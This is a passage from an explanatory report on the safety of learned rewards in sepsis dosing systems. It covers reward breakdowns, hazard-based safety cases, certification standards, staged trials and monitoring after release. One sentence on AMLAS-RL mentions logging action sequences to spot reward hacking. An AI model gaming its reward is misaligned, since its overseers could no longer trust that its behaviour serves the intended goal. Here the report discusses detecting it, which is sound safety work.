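
| | Dose A | Dose B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 80% | 84% |
| Expected points for survival and death | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Expected points for falling lactate | 2.0 | 0.5 |
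| Total | 11.0 | 10.7 |

An explanation like the one in the simulated ward would present dose A as slightly better than dose B. The breakdown shows that the system recommends A even though it predicts four more deaths per 100 patients with A than with B. A doctor could object to that without knowing anything about neural networks. A list of the most influential measurements would not reveal the problem, and neither would a check of the survival predictions, which could be perfectly accurate.

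Such a breakdown requires a reward with separate, readable parts and a prediction for each part. This strengthens Rudin's case for readable rewards, even if the policy remains a neural network. The predictions can still be wrong because of confounding, and the points can depend on which of several equally well-fitting rewards the developer chose.

Clinicians and patients can discuss the objective in a meeting before the system is in use, so the evidence about hurried decisions applies less directly. Patients are also better able to dispute a priority, such as how much it matters to avoid lifelong dialysis, than a prediction, such as whether a vasopressor will lower their lactate. The bedside explanation then only needs to warn the doctor when the agreed priorities lead to a strange recommendation or do not fit this patient.

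### A test a hospital could run

A hospital considering a sepsis system could test its explanations on 30 of its own past patients:

1. Run the real system on these patients, and have a panel of intensive-care specialists judge the doses without seeing the explanations. Assemble 20 sound recommendations and 10 faulty ones.
2. Include several kinds of fault. Some can be the system's own mistakes. Others can come from an outdated lactate result or from a policy retrained on a reward with bad weights. Let the software generate a new explanation for each.
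3. Show each doctor half of the sound cases and half of the faulty ones with explanations, and the rest with the dose alone. Choose the halves at random for each doctor.
4. Use the screen that the ward will use. Ask for the doctor's own dose first only if the released software will do so.
5. Record the final dose, whether the doctor would stop the recommendation, any request for senior help, and the time taken.

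The faults should be subtle, because doctors in the simulated ward already stopped 83% of the extreme doses. A study would need about 370 faulty recommendations with explanations and 370 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 83% to 90%. If doctors stop only half of the subtler faults, detecting a rise to 65% would take about 170 of each, or 34 doctors who each see five of each kind. Doctors in the prescribing experiment took about 83 seconds per case, so 30 cases would take roughly 40 minutes. These sample sizes treat all decisions as independent, so a statistician should adjust them for the repeated use of the same doctors and cases.

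If more doctors are available, some should see an explanation generated for a different patient. If it works as well as the right patient's explanation, doctors are responding to the presence of an explanation and ignoring its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which explanations increased the influence of AI advice whether they were good or bad.

The hospital should set the pass mark before the test. For example, it might require explanations to increase the share of faulty doses that doctors stop by at least 10 percentage points, and the share of sound doses they stop by no more than 3. A sample large enough to test the first requirement may be too small to confirm the second, so the hospital should report confidence intervals for both. It should also ask doctors to rate the explanations, but use the ratings only to improve the design, because ratings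 did not predict behaviour in either sepsis experiment.

Explanations that pass should then go through a smaller trial in a simulated ward, where doctors are interrupted and make several decisions about the same patient. Doctors may not correct a persistent fault from experience alone. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's incorrect classification of patients. If explanations make doctors accept more of both the sound and the faulty doses, the hospital should remove the explanations from the bedside screen and leave them for developers to use in looking for faults.

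## Building a safety case in medicine, aviation and road transport

By this stage a developer has results such as a reward that passed its audits, an estimate of mortality under the policy, a proof about dose limits and a trial of the bedside screen. Somebody still has to decide whether these results together justify using the system on patients. Industries such as nuclear power and railways organise that decision around a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

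### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the system never recommends the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure". Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part developers most easily leave out. Suppose a developer runs a sepsis policy on 10,000 past cases from Boston and finds no such recommendation. This result supports the claim for Boston. To apply the claim to a ward in London, the developer has to argue that the ward's patients, monitors and record-keeping are similar enough to Boston's, which needs its own evidence.

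The claims in a safety case come from hazard analysis, where a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. The safety team lists the ways the system could contribute to a hazard, judges how likely and how severe each would be, and sets a requirement to prevent or limit it. The case must then show that the system meets each requirement. A system that doses two drugs could give too much or too little of either, which makes four obvious hazards. Others come from its surroundings, such as an outdated lactate result or a doctor who reads the wrong patient's screen. An assessor can check that every hazard has a claim, and can disregard any test result that does not support one.

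AMLAS, the University of York method that Hawkins and colleagues describe, starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and proceeds through six stages: scope, requirements for the learned component, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer writes part of the safety argument and collects the evidence for it. After a failure, the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

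### The AI Clinician's four hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied this method to the AI Clinician. Since specialists disagree about doses, the researchers looked for decisions that almost any of them would call dangerous. They then counted these decisions at 984,269 points in the MIMIC-III records:

| Hazard | Points where it could arise | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
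|---|---|---|
| A. Mean blood pressure below 55, no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Mean blood pressure above 95, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Normal or high blood pressure, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

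Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. For hazards A, B and D, the AI Clinician recommended the unsafe dose significantly less often than clinicians gave it at the same points, but the difference for hazard C was not significant. In total, clinicians made one of the four unsafe decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times, about 7% fewer.

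When doctors do something "unsafe" more than half the time, the definition probably includes decisions they made for good reasons. Festor and colleagues found that patients in hazard A tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. In hazard B, a doctor may raise blood pressure deliberately after certain brain haemorrhages.

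The definitions also miss cases. The traditional target for mean blood pressure in sepsis is above 65, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, but the definitions do not count an untreated patient with a pressure of 58 as a hazard. The significance test treats every data point as a separate case, although each patient contributes many, so its p-values are too small. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* mentions five unsafe scenarios, but the paper has only four. There may be a simple explanation, but a safety case should record why the team dropped a hazard.

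### Putting the hazards into the reward

Festor and colleagues kept the original reward for survival but subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the records met one of the four definitions of an unsafe decision, then retrained the policy. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians' total. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure.

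About one in 52 recommendations was still unsafe by the researchers' own definitions. One likely reason is that everyone in one of the AI Clinician's 750 states gets the same dose, although their blood pressures differ. A penalty also only discourages a decision and doesn't rule it out. A shield that checks the patient's actual blood pressure could block hazards A and B completely, but it would also block the deliberate exceptions unless doctors could override it.

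The size of the penalty deserves the same scrutiny as any other constant in a reward. If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, one flagged decision would lower the expected score as much as a 15-percentage-point rise in the risk of death (ignoring discounting). A patient who survives after seven flagged decisions would score −110, lower than the −100 for a patient who dies after none. This is a large penalty for decisions that may often have been reasonable.

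Festor and colleagues conclude that the change improved safety without harming performance. Their off-policy estimates were 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that about one patient in 400 dies, and a value of 0 that half do. A death rate of one in 400 is not credible for sepsis, so these estimates are poor evidence that the change did not harm performance.

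The improvement in the hazard counts is more credible, but the researchers used the same four hazards to change the reward and to judge the result, so it shows little about other hazards. They name several of these, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. They also left out two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in deployment, and describe the work as necessary but not sufficient. The work is mainly useful as an example of how to define a clinical danger so that it can be measured, change the reward to address it, and measure it again.

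### One branch of a case for a learned reward

The AI Clinician's developers wrote its reward by hand. If the reward comes from data, the case needs extra claims about what the data taught it. Take hazard A, and suppose the developer of a sepsis system wants to claim that training on a learned reward does not lead the system to leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The branch of the case under that claim could look like this:

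| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard definition covers the patients who need treatment | Specialists' judgments of written cases, incident reports, a review of flagged and unflagged patients | Some patients need treatment at 58, and others tolerate 50 |
| 2. The reward reflects what treatment does for these patients | Randomised trials of the drugs, tests in a simulator with known effects | Doctors treated the sicker patients, for reasons missing from the records |
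| 3. Other rewards that fit the data also favour treating them | Policies trained on several rewards, compared patient by patient | The developer tried only similar rewards |
| 4. The trained policy recommends treating them | Its recommendations for such patients at hospitals that played no part in development | The test included too few of them |
| 5. The ward software gives the policy current, correct measurements | Tests with late, missing and wrong values, then a period of silent running | Some faults appear only under unusual conditions |

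The argument is that the system will recommend treatment when it matters if the definition is right, the reward favours treatment, it does so for a sound reason, the policy follows the reward, and the software gives the policy the right data. If any of these five claims fails, the conclusion no longer follows.

Claim 2 is the weakest of the five. A developer can strengthen the others by testing more cases or consulting more specialists, but collecting more records cannot remove the confounding that weakens claim 2. In the AI Clinician study, the untreated patients in hazard A tended to be less ill, so a reward learned from their stays could easily favour leaving low blood pressure untreated.

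A shield that forces some treatment whenever the pressure is below 55 would make claim 4 true even if claim 2 were false. The case for this hazard would then depend mainly on the definition and the measurements, which are easier to check. The developer would have to narrow the claim, because the shield ensures that the patient gets some treatment but doesn't ensure that the dose is right. Claim 2 still matters for the choice between a low and a moderate dose, and only a trial can provide good evidence for it.

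### How much a run of error-free cases proves

Claim 4 depends on the number of cases tested. If a serious error has probability $p$ in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who finds no serious error in 3,000 independent cases can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious errors is at most 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. If the developer finds one serious error, the same bound requires about 4,740 cases.

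An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. A hospital that treats 500 sepsis patients a year and makes 18 dosing decisions for each would make 9,000 decisions, so it could make nine serious errors a year.

Dosing decisions are also rarely independent. At 18 per patient, 3,000 decisions can come from 167 stays. If the policy tends to repeat a mistake throughout a stay, the test has closer to 167 independent cases than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 1.8% of patients.

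The bound also does not reflect how rarely the dangerous situations occur. At the frequencies in the AI Clinician study, a random sample of 3,000 decisions would include about 89 patients with a mean pressure below 55. Even if the policy made no errors on them, its error rate in that group could be as high as 3.3%. The sample would include only about two cases of the situation in hazard C, so the upper bound there would be 78% even with no errors. To test 3,000 low-pressure cases, a developer would have to search through about 100,000 decisions or select the cases deliberately.

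Aviation regulators set a much stricter target of no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. Aviation standards therefore also govern how engineers build a system, and machine learning does not fit those rules well.

### Aviation

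In ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neither method works for a neural network, because engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement and one test case can exercise every neuron, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

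The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to provide "learning assurance" instead. This covers the planned steps by which developers find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the model meets its requirements, including on data it has not seen. Among other things, the agency's guidance asks them to:

- set quality requirements for the data and check that the data meet them
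- measure performance on independent data that reflect real operating conditions
- put a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new data
- show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft does not degrade it

The guidance also requires two forms of explainability. Operational explainability gives pilots or air traffic controllers the information they need while using the system, at a suitable level of detail. Development explainability gives engineers and certifiers a technical account of how the model behaves. Explaining a learned reward falls mainly under development explainability, because pilots in flight, like doctors at the bedside, have little time to study an objective. If developers cannot fully explain a model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

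These objectives would suit a sepsis system quite well, but the 2024 version of the guidance concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers and does not change after release. It mentions reinforcement learning only as a more complex technique to be covered later. EASA also ranks functions by the worst effect a failure could have, with level A the most severe, and will not at first accept machine learning in the top two levels.

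Regulators have begun with much easier cases. In the United States, Collins Aerospace agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration on how to certify a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude, which is a level D function. Engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the slower conventional algorithm it replaces, but a sepsis policy has no such reference.

In November 2025 EASA proposed a rule, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as part of its response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. As of September 2026 the agency was still moving towards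 those requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The guidance is ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next version of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03, which extends it to reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed in August. Developers can use the draft to prepare, but it is not binding.

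The industry's own standard, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), has a narrower scope. Its first issue covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training, and only up to level C. A function whose failure could kill one passenger would normally be at level B. An aviation system as dangerous as vasopressor dosing would therefore be excluded for both its training method and the severity of its failures. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and plans a separate report by June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

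### Road vehicles and the York method

The main road-vehicle documents set fewer limits on the technology. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles, and its scope doesn't exclude reinforcement learning. It adds requirements for data, testing and a safety argument to the industry's older standards on electronic faults and on functions that can be dangerous even when they work as designed.

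UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a complete safety case and independent assessment. It does not prescribe a technology, so it can cover a policy trained by reinforcement learning. But it sets no acceptable level of risk and does not cover the ethics of how a product behaves. A developer who follows it closely must still decide how much risk a driving reward may allow in exchange for progress, a trade-off on which the published driving rewards did very badly.

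AMLAS was written for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Because a policy learns from its own experience, the data stage produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system. The developers log the reward function. After deployment, the team records whole sequences of actions before a failure, which helps it spot reward hacking.

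The paper tests the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of trials. The vehicle succeeded in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials and in 60.8% of the verification team's 500. In 250 trials that started close to an obstacle, it succeeded in only 57.6% and spent about 50% longer in unsafe zones. The lower success rate is weak evidence of a failure, because a vehicle with a true rate of 60% could easily score 57.6% in 250 trials by chance. For the same reason, 60.2% in 1,000 trials does not show that the vehicle meets the requirement. Such a requirement should specify the confidence needed as well as the percentage.

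One printed formula gives the vehicle 10 extra points for hitting the obstacle, and another requires a collision in at least 60% of trials. These are presumably misprints, since the trained vehicle seldom crashed, but they give an assessor good reason to inspect the code that computed the reward as well as its description.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
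| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Published 2024 | Left for later |
| EASA guidance, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft | Included |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Left for later |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Excluded from the first issue |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Not excluded |
| UL 4600 | Published, third edition 2023 | Not excluded |
| AMLAS | Published 2021 | Needs adapting |
| AMLAS-RL | Research paper, 2025 | Included |

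Certification guidance applies less clearly to a learned reward than to the policy, because the reward is used only during development. EASA's guidance focuses on the finished model in the aircraft. It requires applicants to qualify the training environment only if they rely on it as evidence of safety. A reward model could arguably count as part of that environment and not be reviewed in detail, even though it determines what the policy is trained to achieve.

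AMLAS-RL examines the reward, but in its example the developers write the reward by hand. For a reward learned from graded cases, a developer could combine the two York methods, using the original AMLAS for the reward model and AMLAS-RL for the policy. The original AMLAS fits the reward model fairly well because the model learns from labelled examples. Safety requirements for the reward model could include "never scores leaving severe low blood pressure untreated above treating it". The safety case would then have separate evidence for the reward model and the policy.

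### From silent running to a randomised trial

Showing that following the advice helps patients requires evidence from patients. Hospitals can collect this evidence in stages, exposing patients to more risk only as the evidence improves.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system works on live data but the doctors on duty do not see its advice. This can reveal delayed laboratory results, missing measurements and patients unlike those in the training data. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alarm, shows why each hospital should do this. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent researchers later found the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Aviation may adopt a similar stage. Proposed Issue 03 would let systems gather experience in "shadow operations", according to mefby's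 *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

Silent running can show whether each recommendation looks reasonable, but not what would happen to a patient treated according to the policy for three days. This limit matters especially for a series of decisions, because once the doctor gives a different dose from the one recommended, the patient's later condition reflects the doctor's choice. Silent running also can't show how doctors would respond to the advice.

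In the next stage, doctors see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The simulated-ward study supports this, since doctors would have let some unsafe doses through. The first patients should therefore have a senior doctor with time to question each dose.

Only a randomised trial can then show whether the advice improves survival. An observational study of TREWS, a sepsis alarm, covered more than 590,000 hospital visits. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, but those patients may have differed from the others in other ways. Festor and colleagues cite a trial of kidney injury alerts that found possible harm in some settings.

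The AI Clinician's developers planned their bedside studies in this order. The first, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes shadow mode in two British hospital trusts, followed by a stage in which clinicians would see the recommendations. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists 15 planned participants. Even if all 15 were patients and the system made no serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be 18% of patients.

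The registration of the second study, XP2, describes XP1 as a safety test in which off-duty intensive-care doctors looked at batches of patient data. XP2 would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants, including doctors and patients. Only senior doctors would use it, and only for patients in the first 24 hours of sepsis. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the study was meant to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. It was due to finish in June 2023, but the registry entry was last updated that February and lists its status as "unknown", according to AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*. The public registrations therefore do not show whether the system ever advised doctors at the bedside. In May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still described most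 of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

A hospital could make each step depend on evidence such as this:

1. *Before silent running:* a complete list of hazards, a reward and policy that passed their tests on records from other hospitals, and ethical approval for using live data.
2. *Before doctors see the advice:* an upper bound on serious errors below a limit fixed beforehand, both overall and for each hazard. Specialists who do not know which dose came from the system should also have judged a sample of disagreements, and doctors in a simulated ward should have stopped most faulty doses.
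3. *Before a randomised trial:* records showing that doctors on the ward accept sound doses and reject faulty ones, no serious harm traced to the advice, and enough difference from usual care for a trial to detect an effect.
4. *Before routine use:* a trial in which patients did better with the advice, or clearly no worse if the system has another benefit. The results should include the sickest patients and outcomes such as long-term dialysis.

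The second step, silent running, would need 3,000 patients without a serious error to show that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. Twelve hospitals that each treat 500 sepsis patients a year would take about six months to reach that number. The trial would need more patients. If 25% of patients die under usual care, it would need about 3,100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths to 22%. It would need more still if it assigned whole intensive-care units, rather than individual patients, to use the system or not. That may be necessary because a doctor who has learned from the system's advice could apply it to patients in the comparison group.

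## Monitoring after release and controlling changes

A trial shows that a system's advice helped the patients in the trial, given the equipment and standards of care at the time. These conditions change after release, even if nobody changes the code. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical prediction systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four became less reliable, although their models and thresholds stayed the same.

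One of the systems estimated the risk of sepsis. Its calibration slope fell from 0.99 before release to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. During those first six months, the system still ranked patients by risk almost as well as before release, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have noticed the problem late.

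The decline had little association with changes in patient demographics and a stronger association with missing inputs, late data and changes in which measurements were available. For the sepsis system, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. A sepsis dosing policy relies on many of the same inputs.

### How a reward goes out of date

The reward model is usually not used after a dosing policy has been trained, but it still influences every dose through the trained policy. This continues even if the reward stops reflecting good care, and the screen looks the same.

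If a developer learns a reward from records in which doctors gave fluid generously, and later trials favour giving less, the policy will keep recommending generous fluids until someone retrains it on a corrected reward. A change in patients can also make a policy's recommendations outdated. In the earlier blood-pressure example, rewarding treatment itself led to good decisions only while treatment worked better than waiting.

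A new testing schedule can distort a reward. In the reward of Raghu and colleagues, a one-unit fall in lactate in each of two four-hour windows earns about 3.0 points. If the ward starts measuring lactate every eight hours, the same patient earns only 1.9 points for a single two-unit fall, because the tanh function compresses larger changes. A developer who retrained on the new records would be using a different reward even though the formula was the same.

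### What to record for each case

To find such faults, a hospital needs a record of each recommendation that includes:

- the inputs as the policy received them, with the time of each measurement and any missing values
- the recommended dose, and the versions of the policy and the reward model
- the reward score, divided into its parts, and the total reward that the policy predicted
- the dose the clinician gave, when they gave it, and their reason for any override
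- the outcome, including later results such as dialysis after 90 days

The reward score helps distinguish a faulty reward from a sound reward that the policy pursues badly. To compare two doses, the hospital should use the expected total reward estimated by a model separate from the policy, because the score for a single window ignores later effects.

| Pattern in the records | Where to look first |
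|---|---|
| Reward scores stay the same or rise, but more patients of similar severity die or need long-term dialysis | Reward |
| Specialists reject a dose that has a higher expected reward than the one they prefer | Reward |
| Specialists reject a dose that also has a lower expected reward than the one they prefer | Policy |
| Patients earn much less reward than predicted, although the reward still tracks their outcomes | Policy, or a change in the patients |
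| Bad recommendations follow missing or late measurements | Data supply |

These patterns are clues rather than proof. For example, deaths may rise because of an unusually severe flu season that the recorded measurements don't fully capture.

Outcomes also arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, confirming whether a patient had developed sepsis took 3 to 14 days, while missing and delayed inputs could be seen immediately. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that monitoring should also aim to minimise exposure to a faulty model, which may mean choosing a faster measure over a more familiar one.

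### An alarm on overrides

Overrides are quick to count. Suppose clinicians usually override 20% of recommendations, and the system makes 400 a week. If the decisions are independent, the standard error of the weekly rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors above the usual rate sounds at 26%, or 104 overrides. It would give a false alarm only about once a decade. However, if the true rate rose to 23%, the alarm would have only about an 8% chance of sounding each week, so the hospital would wait three months on average.

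In practice, the decisions are not independent. At 18 decisions per patient, 400 recommendations come from only about 22 patients, and a doctor who disagrees with the system about a patient may override it repeatedly that day. In the extreme case, where each patient's recommendations are either all accepted or all overridden, the standard error is 8.5 points and the alarm should sound at about 45%. The hospital should therefore set the limit from the variation it sees between ordinary weeks.

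A steady override rate can also hide growing deference to the system:

| Each week | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations | 40 | 80 |
| Faulty recommendations overridden | 32 | 40 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 48 | 40 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Faulty recommendations followed | 8 | 40 |

In this invented example, the system makes twice as many errors and clinicians catch a smaller share of them, so five times as many faulty doses reach patients, but the alarm does not go off. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that agreement in general may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance.

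The evidence from Kopanitsa's study is also discouraging, because alert acknowledgements and overrides for the sepsis system had no clear association with the loss of calibration. In simulations of a risk model, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) found that greater clinician trust substantially delayed fault detection in one scenario but made little difference in another.

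A better check is to have specialists judge a random sample of recommendations each month, including ones clinicians accepted, without knowing which dose the system recommended. This gives separate estimates of how many recommendations are faulty and how many of the faulty ones clinicians stop. The reviewers can be wrong too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human reviewers.

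### When new records reflect the old reward

Once clinicians follow a system's advice, their decisions are no longer independent evidence of what they value. In the earlier blood-pressure example, doctors treated 62% of patients, which implied a reward 0.5 points higher for treating than for not treating. Suppose new evidence then convinces doctors that treatment makes no difference, so without the system's advice they would treat half of the patients.

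The policy still recommends treatment every time, because treatment has the higher reward. If doctors follow this advice in 80% of cases and use their own judgment in the rest, they treat

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

or 90% of patients. Inverse reinforcement learning on the new records infers a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, in favour of treatment. The doctors' own judgment corresponds to a gap of 0. Relearning has therefore made the error more than four times as large. Another round gives 2.2 again, and the developer may mistake this stability for confirmation.

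Researchers call this kind of loop performative prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that repeated retraining can reach a stable result under certain mathematical conditions when the model has little influence on the data. However, a stable result is not necessarily good. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that success in this theory means making the population highly predictable.

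Rewards learned from outcomes have a similar problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. A reward learned from the same records would not reflect any benefit of ECMO for such patients, because none of them received it.

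Checking accuracy will not reveal harmful self-fulfilling predictions, because they come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies the conditions under which a model harms patients and still predicts well after release. Conversely, if a warning of septic shock leads doctors to prevent the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm, and retraining may remove a useful signal.

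Developers already face this problem. Researchers in Scotland built the fourth version of a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions when family doctors could already see and act on the third version's scores, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

### Ways to break the loop

The simplest remedy is to ask clinicians what dose they would give before they see the recommendation, and to relearn only from those answers. In the blood-pressure example, this would recover the correct gap of 0. Asking takes time at the bedside, so a hospital might do it for a random sample of decisions. The answers will also become less independent as clinicians learn what the system usually recommends.

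A hospital can also withhold the advice from a random group of patients or units to learn what doctors do without the system and whether it still helps. Some patients then go without advice that may benefit them, and the group must be fairly large. If twelve hospitals each treated 500 sepsis patients a year and withheld advice from 10% of them, the combined group would be 600 patients a year, enough to measure a death rate of 25% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

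Balcarcel and colleagues suggest using models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment and account for the treatment that the advice led to. These models work best with data from randomised trials, because predictions based on ordinary records may be confounded.

Developers could instead use only the records from before release. This avoids the feedback but leaves the reward based on old practice. For a preference-based reward, a better compromise is to collect new comparisons from clinicians who have not used the system, and to include patients treated in different ways. This takes more expert time and does not remove the confounding.

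### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law allows the manufacturer to have planned changes authorised in advance through an optional predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends three parts:

1. *Description of modifications:* what the manufacturer plans to change, whether people or software will make the change, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
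2. *Modification protocol:* how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, release the update and inform users.
3. *Impact assessment:* the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

If a change is in the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails the tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the result and not release the change.

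The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance gives an example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer may retrain it for a particular group of patients at particular sites, as the plan describes, but needs a new application if it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The agency replaced this version in August 2025. The current one has the same three parts, and changes must still stay within the device's intended use, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

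None of the examples in the 2024 version involves a learned reward. The FDA does include loss functions and optimisation criteria among the parts of a model that a manufacturer might plan to change, so relearning a reward does not seem to be excluded in principle. However, a new reward can change the device's medical priorities even if its stated purpose stays the same.

Suppose a sepsis system's intended use is to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses for adults with septic shock. If relearning raised the lactate weight in the reward of Raghu and colleagues from 2 to 3, the intended use would stay the same. But the risk of death that lowering lactate by one unit could offset in the reward would rise from about 5% to 7.6%. Agreement with doctors might hardly change, so a plan that tested only agreement could allow this change.

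A plausible reading of the guidance would divide changes to a sepsis system like this:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining the policy on new patients with the same reward | Probably |
| Refitting the reward to more comparisons, with the same grading protocol and fixed limits on its trade-offs | Possibly |
| New grading instructions | Probably not, because they change the reference standard |
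| Adding a new goal, such as shorter hospital stays | Probably not, because it changes what the device is meant to achieve |
| Recommending doses for children | No, because they are outside the intended use |

For the second row, the protocol should exclude judgments that the system's advice may have influenced, limit the risks allowed under the reward, and require a patient-by-patient comparison of the old and new recommendations. The FDA recommends testing each update against both the previous version and the original device. Testing against the original matters for rewards because small changes add up. If each update could raise the accepted risk of death by half a percentage point, ten updates could raise it by five points, even though each would pass a comparison with the previous version.

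The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version. Returning to one helps after a bad update, but not when standards of care have changed, because the earlier reward is then at least as outdated. In that case, the hospital may have to switch the system off until the developer corrects the reward.

### Legal duties and current practice

In Europe, medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. Article 72 of the AI Act adds a duty to plan and carry out continuous monitoring of high-risk AI systems throughout their life. This duty will apply to a sepsis system from August 2028. But *Navigating uncharted waters* reports that it's unclear what a good monitoring system would look like. It also reports that the Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 medical device providers in 2023 and 2024 and found inadequate monitoring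 at all of them. Nearly half had no monitoring plan.

In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the US FDA requested comments on which measures, data sources and alarms people use, how they respond when performance declines, and how clinicians' behaviour affects a device over time. It was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request was not guidance, and none of its questions covered whether a system's training objective still reflects good care.

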